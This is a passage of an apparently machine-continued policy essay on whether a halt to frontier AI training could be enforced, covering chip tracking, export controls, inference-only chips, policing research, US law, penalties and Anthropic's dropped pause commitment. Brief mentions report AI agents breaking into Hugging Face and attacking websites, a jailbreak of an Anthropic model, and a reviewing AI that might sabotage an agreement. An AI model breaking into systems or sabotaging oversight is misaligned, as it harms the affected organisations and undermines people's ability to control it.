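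Distributed training also makes it risky to exempt small users from monitoring. Scher and colleagues, for example, would leave clusters of 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Twenty such clusters would together contain 320 H100-equivalents, worth about $10 million at 2025 prices. If they could train a model together without losing any speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days. Slow connections between them would make this take longer, but how much longer depends on training methods that are still improving.

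Barnett suggests that governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips that people may keep, or ask internet providers to look for unusual data transfers. He concedes that competent adversaries might evade the internet monitoring, and that a lower chip limit would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. He would also have intelligence agencies look for such operations directly. Twenty groups of owners have to recruit, pay and coordinate people, any of whom might talk, so human sources may be more useful than satellites.

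### What export controls show so far

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls are the closest we have to a real-world test of chip tracking. They are an easier test than a moratorium would be, because they only have to keep chips away from certain buyers rather than account for every chip in the world.

Smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate for China, so the 1.1 million above omits the chips that got past the controls. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no formal records, in which case financial investigators and supply-chain audits would not find them. Fithian is more optimistic. He told Nautilus that AI chips leave "massive paper trails", partly because a business that hides $10 million of equipment from the tax authorities loses a large deduction. That is a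 good reason to expect honest companies to register their chips, but a weaker reason to expect it of smugglers, who have already decided that the chips are worth the risk of prosecution.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any. Counting chips will not reveal this, because the owner and the user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI, and the arrangements for a given site are often secret. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported. To enforce that rule, officials need to know who a data centre's customers are, and satellite images do not show this.

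Scher and Thiergart describe a way for a chip to help report its own location. The chip exchanges signals with servers in known places, and the time each reply takes shows roughly how far away it is. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so they think the method probably needs better protection against tampering than chips had in 2024. The method would suit new chips best, though manufacturers could add a second processor to existing ones.

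The controls do not seem to have pushed Chinese developers off American hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in early May 2026. Many leading developers in China and the United States had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, and Zhipu was the only notable lab it could identify as using Huawei's. This is weak evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia has designed less powerful chips for lawful sale to China and many developers disclose nothing about their hardware.

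Export controls may have done more to limit China's total number of chips. Epoch attributes only about one in eighteen of the world's H100-equivalents to Chinese owners, and Fithian said that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. If that is right, the controls have worked tolerably well against the largest training runs. They are much less help to anyone who has to find 1,000 particular chips, which is one in every 20,000.

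### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan that would rely less on finding chips. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Governments would phase out the older chips as replacements arrived. The researchers imagine a pause of about ten years, which the United States and China would both be willing to join if each could verify the other's compliance.

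The plan puts most of the burden on the supply chain, where enforcement is easiest. In Mint, Fithian and his co-authors, who support the plan, accept that nobody may ever detect one person training a small model on one computer. They want inspectors to catch runs well beyond today's frontier, which they say would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A cheat would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else for that whole time.

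Inference-only chips already exist in some form. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes OpenAI's own chip as inference-only and expects the company to keep relying on Nvidia for training. But a treaty would need evidence about what a determined government could make the chip do, not just its intended use. A chip with a model's parameters fixed in its circuits offers a stronger guarantee against use for training. Taalas has built one around Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and AMD bought Taalas in August 2026, according to the sources listed in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). Researchers in China proposed another hardwired design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

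Such chips have had limited commercial appeal because developers replace their models often. Fithian and his co-authors argue that a pause would remove this drawback, which seems right. But a frontier model is far larger than Llama 3.1 8B, and the factories would need time to change over.

Meanwhile, the old chips would still exist. Koopmanschap and Barten leave about a million of them unaccounted for, and a tenth of those would be about as many as OpenAI used for Astra. No single owner is likely to hold that many, but a government might assemble them. Barnett warns that states expecting a prohibition could stockpile chips beforehand, and a long public debate about a hardwired pause would give them plenty of notice. The plan's supporters say in Mint that it might not last without a comprehensive enough census. They would also need to verify that registered chips were not training new models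 during the changeover, and Fithian acknowledged to Nautilus that the tools for this are still in development.

The assumption about time is the hardest to defend. An Astra-sized run on 100,000 H100s would use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and newer chips would do more. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same result would take about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP after ten years, which 16 H100s could do in 15 days. Threefold is a cautious figure, since the estimates Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

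A pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large training runs. But the inference-only chips would keep running today's models, and Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could improve algorithms rapidly through inference alone. Fithian and his co-authors acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. For the pause to last a decade, governments would probably have to restrict the research as well as the chips.

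## Can research itself be policed?

Research is much harder to notice than a frontier training run. It can take place in a notebook or a few days of experiments on rented hardware, and a finished idea can be sent in an email. Yet Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months, because better algorithms would otherwise keep making the limit on compute less effective.

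Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, countries would promise not to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, which could include the design of more efficient AI chips as well as better training methods. Whether anyone could enforce this depends largely on how much equipment the research needs and how many people can do it.

### How much computing an idea needs

In an earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted how fast the hardware was.

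Researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Counting total operations gave a similar answer. A cap of roughly 10²¹ FLOP, the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would have ruled out only about half. The inventors of the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for every model in their paper. At the working figure used earlier, a single H100 could repeat all of that in 28 hours:

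4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁵ seconds

Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so half of these innovations could have come from a cluster half that size. Barnett concludes that caps on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as laws against the research itself.

The study's gaps could bias its estimates in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so each innovation took more resources than the papers show. Many of the papers also didn't test their idea at large scale. Barnett did not cover closed developers such as OpenAI, or the training that follows pretraining. However, the researchers behind the innovations had little reason to conserve resources, and some could probably have used fewer.

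The compute behind a typical innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would allow no training run to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow research. But researchers may have used more chips only because they had more, and 1,000 H100s is still a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect.

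### How much computing it takes to know an idea is good

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a better reason to think that limits on compute would also slow research. They tried to find the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model, measured how much more compute it then needed, and found that the improvements together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

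They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance target. They extrapolated that it would reach about 350-fold at about 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023 but far below the largest. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer and adopting a better rule for balancing a model's size against its data together made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

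If the biggest improvements look modest in small tests, a secret laboratory with a few dozen chips will struggle to tell which of its ideas matter. To find out, it has to run larger experiments, which inspectors are more likely to notice. But this argument extrapolates a long way from small models. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and their history stops at 2023, so it misses most of the work on models that reason at length before answering.

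The two studies can be reconciled by looking at the transformer, which appears in both. Its inventors needed very little compute, and it was well ahead of the LSTM even in Gundlach's small tests. Researchers needed larger runs to learn how much that lead would grow. A laboratory under a strict compute cap would probably still have found the transformer, but it could easily have missed the rule about data, whose benefits hardly appear in small runs.

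*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a less comfortable reading of Gundlach's result: researchers may have found methods that work well at scale because they were scaling up. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well on a few chips, which are the ones that would most undermine a moratorium. Barnett also thinks this shift is plausible.

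### How many people would need watching

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors listed in reports on six models and rounded up to allow for companies that publish no such list. The core group probably numbers in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model.

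About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure for the people who matter. A government could track that many, and would have a fair chance of noticing if a rival recruited the best of them for a secret programme. But Barnett points out that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that states may not let inspectors into classified programmes.

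Most people would stop doing frontier AI research if it became a crime. Scher informally estimates that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because companies would lose investors and most researchers want to stay within the law. Scher calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced.

Policing research could help a lot if it deterred most researchers, even if it didn't catch all of them. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, ten years at 10% of the usual effort would bring one year's worth of ordinary progress, and the compute needed for a given ability would fall threefold instead of 59,000-fold. In the earlier example, 16 H100s could match an Astra-sized run in 15 days after a decade of ordinary progress. After a decade at 10% effort, they would need about 800 years. The actual slowdown would probably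 be smaller, since the people who kept working might be unusually able or have a government behind them.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. Scher describes 28 mechanisms that might give countries confidence that others are complying, grouped into four categories by what they target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
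| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training for new methods, monitoring of what people ask models to do |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Stopping developers from building AI that can do AI research, protecting trade secrets |

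A declared organisation, such as OpenAI, is one that has the skill to do forbidden research and accepts monitoring so that it can continue permitted work.

Whistleblower rewards are among the easiest measures to set up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests copying this scheme, with anonymity for the informant and asylum for their family. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best means of finding secret projects. But a secret government laboratory would pay no fine, so the rewards would need another source of funding. Scher and colleagues warn that a state may see such payments as bribing its citizens to betray it.

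Resident auditors would need no new technology either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher and colleagues would similarly place auditors inside selected AI organisations. The auditors' job would be harder than that of reactor inspectors, who can compare a reading with a written limit. An AI auditor would have to judge whether an experiment advances general capabilities, and most people qualified to do that probably work for the companies being audited. Under the proposal, the United States and China would supply the auditors, so an American company might have to show its research to someone chosen by the Chinese government.

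Automated code review might ease that last problem. An AI system would read an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell human inspectors only whether it had found a breach. Programmers already use AI to look for bugs, and developers could adapt some of those tools, but it is too early to rely on this approach. Outsiders still need a way to confirm that all the code went through the review. They also need to know that the reviewing AI is competent, that nobody can trick it, and that it is not trying to sabotage the agreement.

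The review of declared training relies on the fact that good ideas need large runs. A laboratory that discovered a better algorithm on 50 hidden chips would need thousands more to build a frontier model with it, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored. Before using one, the laboratory would have to submit its code, and reviewers would check that every method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Scher considers this review especially valuable, but it is among the mechanisms that need the most research and development. It also would not stop a laboratory with a large enough hidden data centre of its own, which Scher regards as the hardest problem.

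Scher remains unsure how easy verification would be. The methods available now mostly depend on people talking, while most of the methods that would check the research itself haven't been built yet.

### When AI does the research

People are also doing a shrinking share of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's AI agents completed 23% unaided in March and 46% in October. By late summer the agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Humans still set the direction, and agents seldom did high-level planning.

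A secret project that needs ten people instead of 500 has far fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer experts whose absence an intelligence agency could notice. The AI systems are also easy to hide. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but Barnett notes that running one takes only a few. The largest open models occupy about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A country that deleted such a model might never prove that no copies survived.

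The plan by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. OpenAI's figures make that hard to assume today, which undermines this part of the plan. An agreement signed now would probably have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them.

One way to police research is to scan everything users ask a model and everything it produces for signs of forbidden work. Companies already scan for attempts to make weapons, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the scanning covers every chip would be much harder, and users could disguise what they were doing. Another way is to make chips run only approved models. The closest precedent is the copy protection on films and music, which people have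 repeatedly broken.

Automation makes research easier to police in one respect, because intensively monitoring a software agent raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a scientist. Governments could log every step an agent takes without having to search anyone's home.

If experiments still need a lot of compute, it may also matter less who does the research, because inspectors could concentrate on the chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges that the evidence on this is mixed. Help Net Security's account of OpenAI's report suggests that compute could become a tighter constraint as agents remove other bottlenecks. But *TasteVal* (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 got more out of its experiments when it was allowed to reason for longer. To that extent, reasoning can replace experiments. Reasoning also uses chips, but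 copies of a model working separately do not need the fast connections that make a training cluster conspicuous, so their owner could scatter them across many small sites.

### Privacy, open science and the fear of tyranny

Several of the mechanisms Scher lists could be abused, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces without personal devices, and official review of papers before publication. Scanning every chatbot conversation would affect many people besides researchers. Scher accepts that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage unrelated work by applying the rules badly.

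Restricting publication would also hurt scientists, because open publication lets outsiders find mistakes and build defences. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) acknowledges that restricting access concentrates power, but argues that complete openness may no longer be workable for some risks, such as biological ones, where attackers may gain more from new knowledge than defenders do. A government ban on publishing research would raise legal questions, including whether it violates free speech protections in the United States.

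Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett) made a broader objection in 2023. Matthew Barnett argued that chips and algorithms keep improving, so training a powerful AI eventually becomes cheap enough for a great many people. Any country that allowed it could become immensely rich, and governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, where the temptation is much smaller. He concluded that the world would plausibly need a global police state to keep a ban going for more than a few decades, though he was not certain. Belrose thought a global pause was unlikely to happen at all. She feared that if it did, the institutions enforcing it could turn into a permanent worldwide tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in its own right.

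Scher and colleagues reply that continuing as we are is a greater danger to freedom. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence it can control, perhaps one to ten people could gain unrivalled power with little public oversight. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency would limit abuse. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a weaker one for anyone who doesn't, because people would definitely be surveilled to prevent a danger that might never arise.

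Matthew Barnett was in that second position. He agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state if it were clearly imminent, but he thought the arguments for expecting a catastrophe had little to do with how real AI systems behaved. There is now more evidence of how they behave, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though nothing so far comes close to the catastrophe he had in mind.

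His objection also applies much more to a very long halt than to a short one. For a few years, governments could concentrate on large data centres and some tens of thousands of specialists, which is intrusive for those people but far from a police state. The halt becomes harder to enforce if research continues in secret and training comes to need so little computing power that a home computer is enough. A government that shared Scher and colleagues' objection to monitoring home computers would then have to let the halt fail.

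## Can one country halt its own AI companies?

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the United States is the obvious country to examine. In 2023 John Villasenor, writing for Brookings, argued that a US moratorium on training large models would be legally dubious and very hard to enforce. He said that no federal or state body had clear authority to order one, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, might give companies a right to train models. He also expected the government to rely on companies to certify their own compliance, because it would not raid them. Events have since tested his points about authority and self-certification, most directly in June 2026, when the government forced a developer to switch off its two best models. The closest guide to his free-speech argument is still a group of court cases from the 1990s.

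### The order that took two models offline

In a letter on 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

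The government seems to have been worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra protections against misuse for hacking. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Hadas Gold, 2026) identified Amazon as the company that had reported a way past them. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland).

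Villasenor was right that no agency had clear authority, but the Commerce Department still kept a product off the market for more than two weeks. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains how far Lutnick had stretched the law. He relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. That rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreigner. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

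An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic itself obeyed, and the dispute ended before a court could have had much effect. A company that doubts an order is lawful may still choose to obey rather than spend months in litigation under threat of prosecution, especially if it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was that month.

Sometimes the government does not need to order a company to hold back a model. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners because the White House asked it to. Earlier in June 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The scheme was formally voluntary, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

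None of this gives the government a good way to stop training, because export law controls who receives a technology. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so an order could probably keep foreign researchers away from an unreleased model. That would slow a laboratory that employs many of them, but their American colleagues could keep working.

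A training moratorium would therefore need a new law. Villasenor accepted that Congress has broad but not unlimited power to regulate commerce, and he expected any moratorium to face an immediate court challenge. Congress has been slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A separate bill aimed at catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a hearing. It would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept outside review, but it would not halt anything. The wider package would also override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models, which would probably stop a state from imposing its own training moratorium.

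The June order also shows the danger of leaving a halt to one official's discretion. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models in extraordinary situations. But in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, he criticised this order because it did not follow a clear process that applied to the whole industry. Anthropic made much the same complaint and asked for a process set out in law. Nobody outside the government could rule out revenge as the motive, which is reason enough to want such a process.

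### Is training a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment protects people's right to receive information as well as their right to speak. Villasenor reasoned that a company might therefore have a right to train a model on a large body of text it has lawfully collected. He called this argument good but untested.

The closest precedents are from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Putting the code on the internet counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999, by two votes to one, and found the licensing rules unconstitutional. The majority objected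 that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, a firm deadline or adequate review by a court. The decision never became binding precedent, because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

The government did better in Washington, where a judge in 1996 upheld its decision to let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption code on his website. The court held that the First Amendment covers source code, but that the government may still regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

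A limit on training compute would have a fair chance of passing that test. It restricts how much arithmetic a developer can do, regardless of what the model learns or what the developer wants to express. Preventing a catastrophe is a substantial interest, although the government would have to persuade a court that the danger was real. The case for treating a model's parameters as speech is also weaker than the case for source code, because programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas, and nobody can read billions of numbers that way.

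The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose are much more vulnerable. A ban on publishing a better training algorithm would stop one scientist from explaining an idea to another, which is close to what the government tried to do to Bernstein. Licensing would be safer if the law set out criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Lutnick's letter included an application procedure, but it gave no reason for the licence requirement, which was to last until further notice. The Ninth Circuit panel objected to similar faults in Bernstein's case, though that case was about publication and Lutnick's letter restricted access to a commercial service.

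### Asking a judge for a halt

Villasenor was looking for a regulator with the power to order a moratorium, but four nonprofits have gone to court instead. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The nonprofits want the court to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

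The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets a judge order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. The nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property, and cite attacks by AI agents on businesses and government websites. They also quote the companies' leaders on the risk of catastrophe. The law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves, so the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a case brought by a doctors' association.

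A court order would have force, because a company that defied it would be in contempt. But this one would bind only five companies, and the judge would have to define a new model, which even legislators with expert staff have struggled to do. The plaintiffs' strongest evidence is about specific attacks that have already happened, so a judge who accepted all of it could order better containment and monitoring without halting development.

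Some state governments are asking for less than a complete halt. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the models share human values. These requests look easier to win than a complete halt, though the eight states' condition could amount to an indefinite ban if nobody knows how to meet it.

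The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the European market, but it doesn't let the Commission stop training elsewhere. China already requires companies to register many public AI services before launch, and if its government ordered a company to stop, it would face far less resistance from the courts than the US government would.

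### Taking a company's word for it

Anyone could check whether Anthropic had obeyed the June order by seeing whether the models answered, but customers can't see whether a company is training its next model. After Florida filed its motion, an OpenAI spokesperson said that training of the company's strongest models had stopped and would restart only with more safeguards in place. The public had to take the company's word for that, much as Villasenor predicted.

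Outside audits would help. In June, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require the largest developers to undergo two audits a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules, Lau and colleagues reported. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days, so an auditor who visited twice a year would have to rely on records of what the chips had done between visits. How far the auditor could trust those records would depend on the methods for verifying them, most of which still need work.

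### Why a company keeps going

A company that believes AI is dangerous can stop without waiting for a law. Tim Juvshik, a philosopher then at Clemson University, argued in 2023 that good intentions would probably not be enough. He compared pausing to paying a subway fare. Everyone benefits if everyone pays, but each passenger is better off riding free while the others pay. If one AI company pauses, the others share in whatever safety the pause brings and can also take its customers.

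Suppose two companies, A and B, can each pause or continue. The numbers below are invented and show how well each company does, with A's result first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 5 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by continuing. So A gets 2 more by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not solve it, because each company would still gain by breaking a promise to pause.

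The example leaves out the possibility that racing endangers the company itself. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four, and that outcome would harm his company too. Suppose each company loses 3 whenever at least one of them continues. Then a company that continues alone gets 2, less than the 3 it would get from a joint pause. But a company that pauses alone gets −3, less than the −1 it would get if both continued. Each company would therefore willingly pause if it were sure the other would too, but would otherwise continue.

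If AI companies are willing to pause as long as their rivals do, a government mainly has to show each company that the others have really stopped. It has to punish companies that would rather keep going while their rivals pause. Company leaders mostly talk as if they would pause if others did, and Demis Hassabis has offered to do so if everyone else would. A law still needs penalties, because a single company that cares less about the danger, or believes in it less, has a commercial reason to cheat.

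### How large a penalty has to be

Let *G* be what a company gains by continuing in secret, *F* the penalty if it is caught and *p* the chance of that happening. On average, cheating costs the company *p* × *F*. If it cares only about its average result, it complies when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *G* ÷ *F*

In the first version of the example, *G* is 2 whether or not the rival pauses. With a penalty of 10, the company is indifferent when the chance of detection is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, and does better by complying when the chance is higher. A chance above 20% would also remove the reason to race, since neither company would have to worry about what the other does.

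The chance of detection here has to include the chance of conviction. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a secret run and prosecutors then have a 40% chance of winning the case, the combined chance is 20%. A vague definition of the offence makes conviction less likely, so it weakens deterrence even when the inspectors are good. A combined chance of 20% seems easily achievable for a run that needs 100,000 chips. For a small run in an unmarked building, the chance might be 2%, and the penalty would have to be 100.

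Actual penalties may be much too small to enforce a halt. A company that paid $1 million a day for a year would owe $365 million, about 0.04% of the $965 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic by June 2026. The fine may be large enough to make developers publish plans and submit to audits, which is the draft bill's purpose. But it would not deter a company that expected a secret training run to add even 1% to its value.

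The opposite problem arises with the harshest corporate penalty, which is to dissolve the company, as the Sanders and Casar bill would. A company cannot lose more than everything. Suppose it is worth 1 if it obeys the law and 3 if it cheats successfully. If it is caught it is worth nothing, so cheating is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) on average. Obeying is the better choice only if

3 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 1, which means *p* ≥ 2/3

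Even a penalty that destroyed the company would deter it only if the government had at least a two-in-three chance of catching it. If success would multiply the company's value by ten, the chance would have to be 90%. This is a good argument for punishing executives personally, since they have more to lose than their shares. It is also a reason to focus on stopping training runs in progress, because a company that expects inspectors to interrupt a run has little to gain by starting it.

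### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Damage to reputation is the main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and the best evidence of how well it works comes from Anthropic. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, a set of rules linking a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards. The original text of this framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, "implicitly requires" the company to pause training if its models outgrow its ability to follow the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that has no such commitment.

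Anthropic (2026) explained that its old approach had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the company had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade governments and rivals to act, and the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. The federal government had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models. For instance, meeting the highest security standard in a report by the research organisation RAND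 would probably require help from national security agencies.

The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would move ahead. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company faced a free-rider problem and chose not to hold back while its competitors continued.

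Critics answered that a promise to stop is worth having only if it holds when rivals don't stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust and examined whether Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter there recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

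Anthropic's promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy widened it to cover any competitor that was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they decided after some hesitation that admitting this was better than keeping a promise it would not follow. They also accept Anthropic's point that the old rule discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. But they fault the company for not correcting the impression that its promise was binding, and they worry that others will use the change as an excuse to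 weaken their own rules.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. It dropped the part of the policy that might have made it fall behind its competitors, before that part had ever required a pause. Despite the damage to its reputation, investors valued the company at $965 billion a few months later. Williams and Freund argued that a company that blames competition for its retreat ought to campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone. Anthropic has since moved in that direction, with Amodei proposing mandatory third-party testing in June.

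OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack shows that a company will sometimes stop voluntarily. But it paused after a public accident, when it had more to lose than usual by continuing.

### Would antitrust law let rivals agree to pause?

If no company wants to pause alone, companies could agree to pause together, but that could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains how courts would decide whether a joint slowdown violates the Act.

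Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any harm. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output. Holland & Knight, a law firm, thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a pause that a court sees as nothing more than such an agreement.

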